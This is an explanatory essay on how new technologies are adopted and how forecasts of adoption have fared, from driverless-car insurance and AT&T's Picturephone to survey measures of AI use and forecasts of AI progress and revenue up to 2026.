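Insurance turns a rare disaster into a regular fee, which a company can put in its prices. An insurer has to be able to estimate the risk, and for driverless cars this is now possible. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles. It found 88 percent fewer claims for property damage and 92 percent fewer for injuries than for human drivers. The paper itself deals with how to price cover when the cars enter places with different conditions. Insurers' usual solution is to mix the company's own record with a general average:

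estimated rate = Z × own rate + (1 − Z) × general rate

Z runs from 0 to 1 and rises as the company collects more miles. An insurer would set it lower for a new city. If the company's record is 90 percent better than average, the estimate is 72 percent better than average with Z at 0.8 and 27 percent better with Z at 0.3. So a company with a good record pays more when it expands, but it can still buy insurance. However, insurance can't restore a permit, and a new product has no record to use in the formula.

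Human sign-off lowers the barrier to adoption only when the reviewer has the time and information to find mistakes. Otherwise it only determines who gets blamed. After the Uber crash, prosecutors charged the employee behind the wheel, who later pleaded guilty to endangerment, but not the company. Remote helpers also make mistakes. In January 2026, a Waymo in Austin stopped for a school bus and sent a question to an agent in Michigan, who wrongly answered "No". The car then drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. The NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, noted that six vehicles passed the bus in all, so drivers at the scene did no better.

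Releasing cars in stages solves the problem RAND raised, that a company needs to drive miles to earn permission to drive them. The company begins with a few cars on easy streets, where it can only learn about common errors. After a million miles without a crash, it can be 95 percent confident that its crash rate is below three per million miles, which is better than the 4.06 that Teoh and colleagues found for human drivers. This is almost no evidence about deaths. But if minor crashes, injuries and serious injuries have all fallen, it is reasonable to expect fewer deaths too, and to let the company add more cars while it collects evidence on deaths. Waymo still releases in stages within each city. According to its *From the road* (2026), it opened its service in San Diego and Tampa gradually in September 2026 and to everyone the next month.

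Releasing in stages works only if the company can return to an earlier stage, as Waymo did when it took its cars off the freeways. Knowing whether a fix has worked is harder. In November 2025 Waymo finished updating its software to stop its cars from passing school buses. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* reports that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration opened an inquiry into the repair a year later, because most of the incidents reported to the agency had happened after the update. Hospitals can also release software in stages, starting with the scans that are most clearly normal. In 2022 European regulators approved ChestLink, which reports on normal chest X-rays without a radiologist and sends all others to one.

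## User preference, and whether a product's features predict its adoption

People kept typing after dictation became faster, and most said they preferred typing. User preference is what people choose when the old way and the new way both work. Forecasters have trouble accounting for it because people can't choose until the product is on sale. AT&T, which ran most of the American telephone system, learned this in the 1970s with the Picturephone, a telephone with a camera and a small screen.

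### The Picturephone

In 1969 Julius Molnar, executive vice president of Bell Labs, AT&T's research arm, predicted that the Picturephone would "displace today's means of communication" before 2000. He also expected it to make many trips unnecessary and hoped it would stop city traffic from growing. He wrote this in *The Picture of the Future*, a special issue of Bell Labs' magazine, which also reported that users in a trial of 41 sets at Westinghouse were enthusiastic. According to Invention & Technology's *Sometimes A Dumb Notion*, company officials forecast 100,000 subscribers by 1975, a million by 1980 and three million by the mid-1980s.

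Picturephone service began in Pittsburgh in 1970 with 38 sets at eight companies, at $160 a month for the first set and 30 minutes of calls. BizTech's *AT&T Picturephone Helped Usher in the Video Conference Era* (2017) reports that only five sets were left there by July 1974. Chicago did best, with a peak of 453 sets in early 1973, according to NYU Poly Archives' *The Picturephone Mod II*. The national total therefore peaked at around 500, or 0.5% of the forecast for 1975. AT&T had also expected a million sets to bring in perhaps a billion dollars a year by 1980. That is about $83 a month per set, so the forecast seems to have assumed that the price would fall by half.

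A. Michael Noll, a former AT&T manager, thinks the Picturephone failed because people did not want it. In *Anatomy of a failure*, he argues that technology and cost had little to do with the failure, and that the picture made calls worse for some users. According to NYU Poly Archives' *The PicturePhone*, he used to poll lecture audiences and found that some people wanted to see the person they were calling, very few wanted to be seen, and a number would have paid extra not to have video.

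The historian Kenneth Lipartito disagrees, arguing that price and privacy cannot explain the failure by themselves (Spaulding 2018, *Reinventing Television and Family Life, 1960-1990*). Other products cost as much when they were new and still succeeded, and people also worried about privacy with cameras and ordinary telephones. Lipartito blames AT&T for not finding a group of early users who would call each other. Some younger managers wanted to give sets to a whole town, but the company feared breaking federal rules.

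In *The Long History of Video Chats* (Uenuma, 2020), AT&T's corporate historian, Sheldon Hochheiser, says that nobody wanted to be among the first users of the video telephone, and that people turned out not to want to be seen routinely on the telephone. *On the persistence of lackluster demand* (Wymbs and Schnaars, 2004) also blames several causes, including the weak economy of the time.

A simple rule shows how these explanations fit together. A person gains by subscribing if

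number of regular contacts × share who have a set × monthly value of seeing each one > monthly price

Suppose a manager has 20 regular contacts and would pay $20 a month to see each of them. If they all had sets, the service would be worth $400 a month to the manager, and its price was $160. But the manager only breaks even once eight of the 20 have sets, and at the start none do. The first subscribers in Pittsburgh could reach 37 other sets, all in the same city, because AT&T did not yet offer long-distance service. A product can fail this way even if everyone would be glad to have it once it was common. If Noll is right, the value of seeing each contact is close to zero, and no number of subscribers would have helped.

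Sales in the 1970s could not settle the question, since both explanations predict almost no sales. Surveys misled AT&T. It questioned nearly 700 people who had tried the device at the 1964 World's Fair, and 45 percent saw a need for one at home, according to *Our love affair with the videophone*. They had just tried it for free, and their answer did not commit them to buying one. The public booths that AT&T opened that year charged $16 to $27 for three minutes. Spaulding reports that they had 71 customers in their first four months and none by the time they closed in 1970.

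AT&T tried again in 1992 with a $1,499 videophone that worked on ordinary telephone lines, and that failed too. Because the new device removed the cost of special wiring, its failure gives Noll some support, but price and picture quality could also explain it. Two people still had to spend about $3,000 between them to see each other, and one reporter thought the moving picture sometimes looked like a series of stills.

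Video calling spread after people already owned the equipment. By the mid-2000s many computers had cameras, and phones followed. Skype arrived in 2003 and Apple's FaceTime in 2010, both free or nearly free. The price in the rule above fell to almost nothing, so a single contact was enough. Then the pandemic restricted in-person meetings, and Zoom said it gained 100 million participants in the first three weeks of April 2020.

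This counts heavily against the view that people have a fixed dislike of being seen. Invention & Technology's claim that most people "simply don't want to see or be seen" was as wrong as Molnar's forecast. Noll still has a point, because video did not displace the ordinary call, as Molnar had expected it would, and plenty of people turn their cameras off in meetings. AT&T's forecast of a million users came true about 25 years late, through software that ran on other companies' machines.

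### Shopping by smart speaker

In February 2018 OC&C Strategy Consultants forecast that Americans would spend $40 billion a year by 2022 on shopping through smart speakers such as Amazon's Echo, up from $1.8 billion in 2017. *Voice Shopping to Reach $40 Billion in U.S* (2018) reports that about 13 percent of households had a speaker, 36 percent of owners used one to shop, and each shopper spent $300 a year. With roughly 126 million households, those figures multiply to about $1.8 billion, the 2017 total.

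OC&C expected 55 percent of households to own a speaker by 2022. That growth in ownership alone would have multiplied spending by a little over four, but OC&C forecast a 22-fold increase. The rest depended on each owner spending about five times as much, which is a forecast about how heavily owners would use their speakers. An investor who checked only speaker sales would have missed this more doubtful part of the forecast.

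The starting figure was doubtful too. RetailWire's *Report says voice commerce is all talk* (2018) cites figures from The Information, a technology news site, showing that only about 2 percent of 50 million Alexa users had bought anything by voice so far that year. Of those buyers, 90 percent did not do so again, which leaves about 100,000 repeat customers.

Speaker ownership also fell short of the forecast 55 percent. *Predicting consumer-technology ownership without a diffusion history* (Vartanova, Selling and colleagues, 2026) found that 39 percent of an online sample of Americans had a speaker at home in 2022, and 34 percent in 2025. The samples do not represent the whole country, but neither figure is close to 55 percent. The only later sales figure is weak. *Voice Shopping*, a web page from Shopify, which sells shop software, gives a projection that voice would make up 0.2 percent of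 online shopping in 2023. Even if that means worldwide online shopping, it comes to about $12 billion, less than a third of what OC&C forecast for the United States alone.

strategy+business' *Shopping by Voice a Hard Sell for Consumers* suggests a reason. Shoppers who moved from computers to phones still had text and pictures, but a speaker offers neither. Someone comparing three kettles has to listen to three descriptions and remember them. People liked the speakers well enough for music and weather reports. Amazon had sold them at cost and counted on the shopping for its profit, and McGraw Hill's *Amazon's Echo Fails to Live up to Expectations* (2022) cites employees' claims that Alexa could lose the company as much as $10 billion that year.

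### Whether features separate successes from failures

A failed product's faults are easy to list in hindsight, but to learn whether they matter, a forecaster also has to look at products that succeeded. Suppose 100 new products reach the market, 80 fail, and 64 of those failures were expensive at launch. High prices seem to explain the failures. But if 15 of the 20 successes were expensive too, then 15 of the 79 expensive products succeeded, or 19 percent, compared with 20 percent of all products. Knowing the price would barely have helped a forecaster predict which products would succeed. Lipartito makes a similar point about the Picturephone.

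In *Diffusion of Innovations*, first published in 1962, the sociologist Everett Rogers proposed the best-known list of features that matter for adoption. It has five, each defined by how potential users perceive it.

| Attribute | What it means | Picturephone, 1970 | Video calls on a smartphone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative advantage | Better than what it replaces | Adds a face to a call, for $160 a month | Adds a face to a call, free |
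| Compatibility | Fits people's habits, values and equipment | Needs extra wiring, and few people are used to being seen | Runs on a phone they already carry |
| Complexity | Hard to understand or use | Low: press one extra button | Low |
| Trialability | People can try it before they commit | At $16 or more for three minutes | Free |
| Observability | Other people can see the results | Few sets to see | Friends and family use it |

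Rogers reported that these attributes explain between 49 and 87 percent of the differences in how fast innovations spread. Most of the studies behind that range measured the attributes after the innovation had spread or failed, which makes it weaker evidence that they can forecast adoption. Scores made in advance can also be badly wrong. Molnar, for example, would have given the Picturephone the highest score for relative advantage, and it failed.

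Louis Tornatzky and Katherine Klein (1982), in *Innovation Characteristics and Innovation Adoption-Implementation*, pooled the results of 75 articles on innovations' characteristics. The three characteristics most consistently linked with adoption were compatibility with what people already did and a clear advantage, which increased it, and complexity, which reduced it. Tornatzky and Klein also criticised the research for explaining adoption afterwards instead of trying to predict it. That weakness limits their result, because a meta-analysis cannot remove a bias that most of its studies share.

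Researchers on technology acceptance asked the narrower question of why one person takes up a tool and another does not. Fred Davis (1989) had 152 people rate computer programs for usefulness and ease of use. Usefulness had a correlation of 0.63 with how much people said they used a program, and ease of use had a correlation of 0.45. A later model, UTAUT, adds the opinions of other people and the support available, and explains about 70 percent of the variation in intention to use a technology. The newest version adds enjoyment, value for money and habit.

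These are good results, but most of the studies compare people who are judging the same product, whereas a forecaster has to compare products. Researchers also often ask about attitudes and intentions in one questionnaire, and someone who has just called a program useful will tend to say they mean to use it. Vartanova and colleagues note that surveys of intentions overestimate what people go on to buy, as AT&T's did in 1964.

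### Predicting ownership from ratings

In an August 2026 paper, Vartanova and colleagues compared products directly, including ones that failed. They tested in four steps how well a product's perceived features predict the share of people who own it.

1. In spring 2022, 678 American adults ticked which of 65 products their household owned, from smart TVs to self-tying shoes. They then rated some of the products they recognised from 1 to 7. The main ratings covered usefulness, fun, ease of use and social influence, meaning whether people use a product because others recommend it.
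2. In January 2025 the researchers asked a similar sample about ownership again.
3. In 2026 they had two AI models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, rate the same products on the same questions.
4. They set one product aside, fitted a formula to the other 64, and used it to predict ownership of the missing one. They repeated this for every product.

If p is the share of people who own a product, the formula is

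ln(p / (1 − p)) = a + b₁ × usefulness + b₂ × fun + b₃ × ease + b₄ × social influence + b₅ × ln(years on the market + 1)

The left side keeps the prediction between 0 and 100 percent. The researchers did not allow any b to fall below zero, so a better rating could never lower the prediction. Ease of use got the most weight whichever model's ratings were used. With Opus 4.7's ratings, a product one standard deviation easier to use than another had about twice the odds of ownership, enough to raise a prediction from 12 to 22 percent.

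| What the prediction used | Average error, percentage points |
|---|---|
| The average ownership of the other products | 15.1 |
| Years on the market | 14.4 |
| Years on the market and human ratings | 12.0 |
| Years on the market and GPT-5.5's ratings | 7.5 |
| Years on the market and Opus 4.7's ratings | 7.1 |

The human ratings helped less than this table suggests. Most of the 65 products were niche, with a median ownership of about 9 percent, while a few were in more than half of households. Guessing 9 percent for every product would have missed by about 13 points on average, which is better than forecasting from the product's age and only about one point worse than using people's ratings.

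The AI ratings did much better, but they may reflect which products had already become popular. All 65 products reached the market between 2002 and 2018, and the models rated them in 2026. Their training data would have included years of articles about the popularity of air fryers and hardly any about automatic pot stirrers. This could lead a model to rate air fryers as easier to use or more widely recommended. The ratings would then contain some of the outcome they are supposed to predict, a problem statisticians call leakage. Setting a product aside in step 4 does not prevent this, because it removes the product from the data used to fit the formula but not from the training data of the model that rated it.

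The ratings of social influence make leakage more plausible, because the two models' ratings agreed with each other but hardly at all with the human ratings. Vartanova and colleagues think the models rated how widely people use a product instead. If so, one of the four predictors is partly a guess at ownership. Leakage can also affect human ratings, since people rating a product in 2022 could see whether their friends had one.

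The researchers tested for leakage by comparing older and newer versions of each model on 16 products launched in 2024 and early 2025. If the newer version's training data included how these products had fared, it should rate the successes higher and the failures lower than the older version did. They found no such pattern. This is mildly reassuring, but the training data for both versions already covered the outcomes of the 65 products in the main test. The researchers accept that their check makes leakage a less likely explanation but doesn't rule it out.

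The ratings also did not predict change in ownership. Ownership in 2022 and the product's age predicted the change by 2025 with an average error of 2.56 points, and adding ratings from any source left the error between 2.55 and 2.61. This was a hard test because ownership of most products barely changed in those three years, but forecasters usually want to predict change.

A fair test would have the models rate products before anyone can know how widely the products were adopted. Vartanova and colleagues have begun to do this by publishing predictions for 11 products from 2025 and 2026. For an ultrasonic chef's knife, the predicted ownership in 2027 is 5.6 percent using Opus 4.7's ratings and 7.9 percent using GPT-5.5's. For a humanoid home robot, it is 1.0 percent using Opus 4.7's ratings and 0.4 percent using GPT-5.5's.

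### Whether people want a human

Most people say they would rather deal with a person than with AI. The consulting firm Gartner surveyed 5,728 customers in December 2023, and 64 percent said they would prefer that companies not use AI in customer service. The most common worry was that it would become harder to reach a person. In Pew Research Center surveys published in 2023, 60 percent of Americans said they would be uncomfortable if their doctor relied on AI, and 66 percent said they would not want to apply for a job with an employer that used AI to help decide whom to hire.

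Some experiments find the same preference in people's behavior. *Machines vs. Humans* (Xueming Luo and colleagues, 2019) studied sales calls to more than 6,200 customers of a Chinese lender. When customers did not know that the caller was a chatbot, it sold as much as experienced staff did. When it identified itself as a chatbot at the start of the call, sales fell by almost 80 percent. The software was equally capable in both cases, so the drop came from what customers thought of it. However, they had not asked for the call and lost nothing by hanging up.

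In *Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence*, Chiara Longoni, Andrea Bonezzi and Carey Morewedge (2019) offered students a free test of their stress levels. Forty percent signed up when they expected a person to make the diagnosis, compared with 26 percent when they expected a computer, even though the researchers gave both groups similar accuracy figures. Moritz Reis and colleagues (2024) showed people identical medical advice under different labels, and people rated it less reliable and less empathetic when the label mentioned AI.

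By contrast, 78 percent of job applicants who could choose between a human recruiter and an AI voice agent for their interview picked the AI. They were part of an experiment with 70,000 applicants for customer service jobs in the Philippines, described in Brian Jabarian and Luca Henkel's *Voice AI in Firms* (2025). The other applicants were assigned to one or the other. Human recruiters made every hiring decision, and applicants interviewed by the AI received 12 percent more job offers.

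This does not directly contradict Pew's survey, which asked Americans about AI that helps to decide. The AI these applicants faced only asked the questions. Applicants who strongly objected may also have dropped out before they were offered the choice. But anyone who used the survey to predict that applicants would avoid AI interviews would have been badly wrong about this employer.

Companies have misjudged this too. In early 2024 Klarna, a Swedish payments company, said its AI assistant was handling two thirds of its customer service chats and doing the work of 700 people. In May 2025 its chief executive said the company had put too much weight on cost, that quality had suffered, and that it was hiring again so that customers could always reach a person. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced in July 2025 that it would cut 45 jobs because of a new voice bot, then reversed the decision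 within weeks and apologised.

News reports of such reversals have the same weakness as lists of famous failures, because a company that automates its call center and leaves it that way rarely makes the news. Klarna's reversal was also partial. Later in 2025 it said the assistant was doing the work of more than 850 people. Its customers got a person for the harder cases, and access to a person was what respondents to Gartner's survey had been most worried about losing.

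Experiments gave forecasters little reason to expect people to take personal problems to AI. *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion* (Castelo, Bos and Lehmann, 2019) found that people trust algorithms less with tasks that seem subjective, such as dating advice, than with factual ones. Yet in a 2025 survey of 1,060 American teenagers by Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that advises parents, 72 percent had used an AI companion at least once and 52 percent did so at least a few times a month. This was not early compared with older forecasts, since Kurzweil predicted in 1999 that people would be starting to have relationships with automated personalities by 2019.

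A chatbot avoids the two problems that historians blame for the Picturephone's failure. It is useful even if nobody else has one, and nobody sees the person using it. In *It's Only a Computer* (2014), Gale Lucas and colleagues had people answer a virtual interviewer's questions about their health and feelings. Those who believed the interviewer was fully automated were less afraid to reveal things about themselves than those who thought a person was controlling it. People may prefer a machine for some conversations because it is not a person.

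The older alternative is also often unavailable. The students in the stress experiment chose between a free test from a person and a free test from a computer, but someone with a worry at two in the morning usually has neither a doctor nor a friend available. In January 2026 OpenAI said that more than 40 million people a day were asking ChatGPT about health.

How much people use chatbots for therapy and companionship depends on the measure. Marc Zao-Sanders (2025), in Harvard Business Review, ranked uses of generative AI from what people posted online and put therapy and companionship first. Aaron Chatterji and colleagues (2025), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, classified a large sample of messages to the chatbot. About 29 percent asked for practical guidance, such as tutoring or how-to advice, but only 1.9 percent were about relationships and personal reflection. People probably post more about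 a chatbot that comforted them than about one that fixed a spreadsheet. But ChatGPT's users were sending about 2.6 billion messages a day by mid-2025, so even 1.9 percent came to roughly 50 million a day.

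## How fast AI is spreading and how forecasts of it have done

The Census Bureau put the share of American businesses using AI in September 2026 at about a quarter, while Ramp, which sells payment cards and expense software, put it at 56 percent. Both figures are probably accurate, because they cover different businesses and measure different behaviour. Scoring a forecast of AI adoption therefore requires knowing which measure the forecaster meant.

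### What the main figures count

*AI is a common workplace tool* (2026), a survey of 2,021 American adults by the research group Epoch AI, has the newest figure for weekly AI use among the general public. For AI use at work, the U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* covers 11 job tasks, from searching for information to coding.

The Bureau also sends a survey to 200,000 businesses every two weeks, asking whether they used AI in the previous two weeks. *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a chart by the consultant Kent Applied, follows the answers through early October 2026, and *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) breaks them down by size of firm. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) compares this survey with Ramp's record of which customers paid for an AI product in a given month, and with McKinsey's worldwide survey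 of 1,719 managers. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveys nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia.

| Who was counted | What counted as use | When | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US adults | Any AI tool in the past week | March 2026 | 50% | Epoch AI |
| US workers | AI for at least one of 11 job tasks | March 2026 | 55% | U.S. Census Bureau |
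| US firms | AI in any business function in the past two weeks | September–October 2026 | 24.6% | Kent Applied |
| US firms with 250 or more employees | The same, averaged over six surveys | To October 2026 | 40.7% | Willison |
| Ramp's US customers | A payment for an AI product that month | September 2026 | 55.9% | Benaich |
| Firms in four countries | Executive says the firm actively uses AI | Published February 2026 | 69% | Yotzov and colleagues |
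| McKinsey's respondents in 97 countries | Regular use in at least one function | May–June 2026 | Nearly 90% | Benaich |

Estimates of AI use among workers vary largely because they cover different time windows. In the survey, 55 percent of workers had used AI for one of the tasks, but only about 39 percent had used it in the previous week and about 13 percent had used it every day. Estimates for 2025 differed for a similar reason. Gallup found that 40 percent of American employees used AI at work, while Pew Research Center found about one in five. Gallup's figure included people who used AI a few times a year, and only 8 percent of employees used it daily. Pew asked workers whether AI did at least some of their work.

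The wording of the question matters just as much in surveys of businesses. The Census Bureau first asked whether a business used AI to produce goods or services. Tabarrok (2026) reports in *AI and Employment* that the share rose from 3.7 percent in September 2023 to about 10 percent in late 2025. In November 2025 the Bureau began asking about AI in any business function, and the share jumped to about 17 percent, a rise about as large as that of the previous two years. The Bureau has since reworded the question again, apparently because of a September 2026 order telling federal agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence". If so, businesses may now answer differently even if their use of AI hasn't changed.

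Large firms use AI more, so a survey that gives them extra weight produces a higher figure, as the two counts by Bonney and colleagues showed. This helps explain McKinsey's figure, since 36 percent of its respondents worked for organisations with revenue above $1 billion.

The size of Ramp's customers does not explain its high figure. *New Data Reveals AI Adoption In Corporate Spaces Leveling Off* (Mousicos, 2025) reports that 37 percent of Ramp's small customers were paying for AI in May 2025, more than twice the share the Census Bureau found among all firms six months later. Businesses that choose a new financial technology company to handle their spending are probably keener on new software in general. Ramp's index also misses some users because it leaves out free tools and AI features inside other software (Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, FRED Blog, *Which businesses are using AI technology?*,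 2026). The share of Ramp's customers who use AI must therefore be above 56 percent, while the share of all American businesses is probably well below that.

Survey figures can also be months old when they are published. Britain's Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade published *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* in October 2026, but interviewers telephoned the 3,503 businesses between 7 January and 21 April. The share of American firms using AI has been rising by about 0.7 percentage points a month. If the British share is rising at the same rate, it was nearly five points higher by publication than midway through the interviews. The survey has the advantage of asking separately about the share of staff who use AI, how often they use it and how much the business spends on it.

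### How much people and firms use it

Most users still do little with AI. Kharazian (2026) reports in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* that 56.8 percent of Ramp's customers paid for AI in October 2026. The median firm spent $16.32 per employee that month, less than the price of one ordinary chatbot subscription. The top 1 percent of firms spent a median of $10,200 per employee, about 600 times as much, and accounted for 80 percent of Ramp customers' spending on OpenAI and Anthropic. Hale (2026) reports in *New data claims small businesses haven't expanded their use of AI* that small businesses use an average of 1.6 AI tools, up from 1.4 three years ago.

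The Census Bureau's survey of workers allows a rough estimate of the time AI saves. Among those who had used AI in the previous week, a quarter said it saved them less than an hour, 31 percent one to two hours, 15 percent three to four hours and 15 percent more than four. Ten percent said it saved nothing, and 3 percent said it made the work take longer. If "more than four" means six hours on average, users saved about two hours each. Averaged over all workers, including those who did not use AI, the saving is about 45 minutes a week, or 2 percent of a 38-hour week. Even this may be too high, since the programmers in METR's 2025 experiment believed AI had saved them time when it had slowed them down.

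Some work has nevertheless moved to AI. Epoch AI's *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026) reports that in July 2026, 20 percent of 1,106 employed adults said AI did all or almost all of at least one task that they or their team used to give to a colleague or contractor. Of the people who design software or computer systems, 57 percent used AI for that task, compared with 25 percent of those who maintain records. Workers kept two thirds of AI output with no more than minor edits, but about one in six of the tasks they used AI for took longer than before.

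### Compared with the personal computer and the internet

The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming made the best-known comparison with earlier technologies in *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (2024). They counted the same thing each time, the share of Americans who used the technology at all, and started the clock when an ordinary person could first get it. With their update from August 2025, the comparison looks like this:

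| Technology | Starting point | Share using it about three years later |
|---|---|---|
| Personal computer | IBM PC, 1981 | 20% |
| Internet | Opening to commercial traffic, 1995 | 30% |
| Generative AI | ChatGPT, late 2022 | 55% |

According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, the share for generative AI had reached 62 percent by May 2026. Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025), who wrote *The Anthropic Economic Index report* at a company that sells AI models, conclude from similar figures that AI's adoption speed is "unprecedented". They add that the personal computer took 20 years after 1981 to reach most American homes.

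AI's lead over the personal computer is much smaller at work. Bick and colleagues found that 28 percent of employed Americans used generative AI for their jobs in August 2024, not quite two years after ChatGPT appeared. About 25 percent used a personal computer at work in 1984, three years after the IBM PC. AI was perhaps a year or so ahead, and part of that lead may be because employers had to buy the computers.

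The cost of starting explains much of the difference in the table. An IBM PC cost more than $1,500 in 1981, and a home user of the early internet needed a computer, a modem and a subscription. ChatGPT was free to anyone who already had an internet connection and a phone or computer. The starting dates are also debatable. Apple had been selling a home computer since 1977, and counting from then would make the computer's spread look even slower. None of these figures measures how much people used the technology, and the 62 percent includes people who ask a chatbot one question a month.

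### Forecasts of what AI could do

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters, who have excellent records on geopolitical questions, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it by less. Mostly, only the leaders of AI companies overestimated it, and Todd thinks they did so only slightly.

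Many of these forecasts came from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute runs. Every month, the institute asks 339 experts from industry, universities and policy for numerical forecasts for specific dates (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). It puts many of the same questions to superforecasters and the public.

METR measures the length of the software tasks that an AI system can complete 80 percent of the time, in hours of work for a human expert. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives median forecasts of this length for the end of 2026 as 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. Todd, who sits on the panel, had forecast six hours, and reports that AI reached three hours in April. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard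 mathematics problems, Todd predicted a score of 32 percent by the end of 2026, more than most panellists expected. AI systems scored 40 percent at the end of 2025 and 94 percent by September 2026.

AI researchers made the largest error. In December 2024, the median forecast among more than 1,000 of them was that AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published its AI agents' computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which is one of the Millennium Prize problems.

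The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that forecasts from the institute's 2022 tournament were also too low, and that superforecasters were again the furthest off.

People who expected fast progress made more accurate forecasts. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scores 421 people who answered a survey at the start of 2025. Half of them thought machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. The group's median forecasts were almost exact on two of five tests and fairly close on two more. They were 20 points too low on a hacking test and seven points too high on one of the programming tests.

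### Forecasts of revenue

Even this optimistic group greatly underestimated AI companies' revenue. It expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualized revenue (roughly the latest month's revenue times twelve) of $16 billion at the end of 2025, but the total was $30.4 billion. Many of the forecasters had assumed revenue would keep doubling or tripling each year, but it grew about 4.8-fold. Part of the error came from the survey, which gave them an outdated starting figure.

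Todd found the same pattern in 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion by the end of the year, but they reached $100 billion by July. *AI 2027*, a scenario most readers considered extreme, projected $38 billion for the largest AI company in September 2026, when Anthropic was at about $65 billion. Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026) estimates that businesses will spend $177 billion on AI this year, more than four times last year's total, though Menlo has invested in Anthropic and benefits when the market looks large.

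Growth may now be slowing. *Introducing the Stripe AI Index* (Tedeschi, 2026) tracks nearly 20,000 AI businesses that take payments through Stripe. Their sales rose 103 percent in the year to 8 November, but annualized growth over the last 13 weeks was about 80 percent, down from 140 percent a few months earlier. Ramp's customers raised their AI spending by only 1.65 percent in October. Todd's forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies by the end of 2026 may be too high.

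Beating a revenue forecast is weak evidence about adoption, because revenue is the number of customers multiplied by the average amount each one spends. The share of Ramp's customers paying for AI rose by a factor of 1.4 between May 2025 and October 2026, from 41 to 56.8 percent. The AI companies' revenue grew many times over in about the same period, mostly because a small group of firms spent far more.

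### Forecasts of use

Forecasts of AI use have missed by less than forecasts of its performance in mathematics. LEAP's experts expected generative AI to assist with 4 percent of American work hours in 2025, but the actual figure was 5.7 percent, so their forecast was about 30 percent too low.

The consultancy Deloitte predicted in late 2024 that a quarter of companies using generative AI would start pilots of AI agents in 2025. In McKinsey's 2025 survey, 62 percent of respondents said their organisations were at least experimenting with agents. McKinsey's respondents lean towards large companies, but the gap is wide enough that Deloitte's forecast was probably too low.

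OpenAI's own target was a little too high. The Financial Times reported in December 2024 that the company wanted a billion users within a year, and in October 2025 it had 800 million weekly users.

Gartner, which sells research and advice to technology buyers, forecast in 2023 that more than 80 percent of enterprises would have used generative AI models or put applications built on them into production by 2026. McKinsey's figure of nearly 90 percent would make the forecast correct, but the Census Bureau's figure for firms with at least 250 employees, 40.7 percent, is about half what Gartner predicted. Neither survey measures exactly what Gartner forecast, so neither can settle whether it was right.

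The worst forecasts of use came from people who thought growth was ending. In June 2025 Mousicos reported that business adoption might be levelling off, because Ramp's index stood at 41 percent in May after ten months of growth. The article cited abandoned pilots and Klarna's return to human customer service as signs of frustration. The index has since risen almost 16 points. Ramp's sample grew from about 30,000 businesses to more than 85,000 over that time, so the new customers may account for some of the rise, but the index had not stopped growing.

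Three months later Apollo Global Management, an investment firm, published a chart of Census data that appeared to show large companies using AI less. Willison redrew it in November 2026. The old and new numbers can't be joined because the Census Bureau changed its question, but use has risen steadily in firms of every size since February 2026. In both cases a short pause looked like a ceiling. Sandberg and colleagues had warned against this mistake, advising that early estimates of a ceiling be treated as a lower bound.

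### Forecasts about agents and jobs

Company leaders were too optimistic mainly about what AI would do to work. In January 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the first AI agents might join the workforce that year and "materially change the output of companies" (quoted in Intelligibberish's *AI Prediction Scorecard*, 2026). Agents did arrive, and programmers adopted them quickly. But nine in ten executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues saw no effect from AI on productivity or employment at their firms over the past three years.

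AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a public scorecard, marks Altman's forecast as missed. It also marks as missed Elon Musk's claim that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and the claim by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that AI would soon write 90 percent of code. Of the five forecasts it had settled by September 2026, only the one that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad came true.

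The Ledger's one in five is a much harsher verdict than Todd's "only a little" too optimistic. Todd allows for delay, and suggests reading a leader's "six months" as six to 18 months. Amodei's forecast does well under that rule, at least at the leading AI companies, where AI now writes most of the code. The Ledger counts a forecast as wrong if it hasn't come true by its date. It also covers the most prominent predictions, which are a poor sample of what leaders say. Musk's claim has so far failed by both standards.

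How far AI agents now work by themselves is in dispute. Stevens (2026), in *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data*, argues that agents running around the clock would spread AI use evenly over the week, with about 14 percent on Sundays. Among Ramp's customers, Sunday's share fell from 9.8 percent in late 2025 to 6.3 percent by the third quarter of 2026, about the same as Sunday's share of card payments. Stevens concludes that employees still start and supervise most AI work.

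That is good evidence against "software factories" that need no staff. It is weaker evidence about how much agents do alone, because an agent that works unsupervised for three hours on a Tuesday afternoon still counts as weekday use, and customer service agents run mostly when customers contact them. Appel and colleagues found that 77 percent of businesses' use of Claude through its programming interface followed automation patterns, in which the user gives Claude a task to complete. Both findings can be true if businesses delegate many short tasks during office hours.

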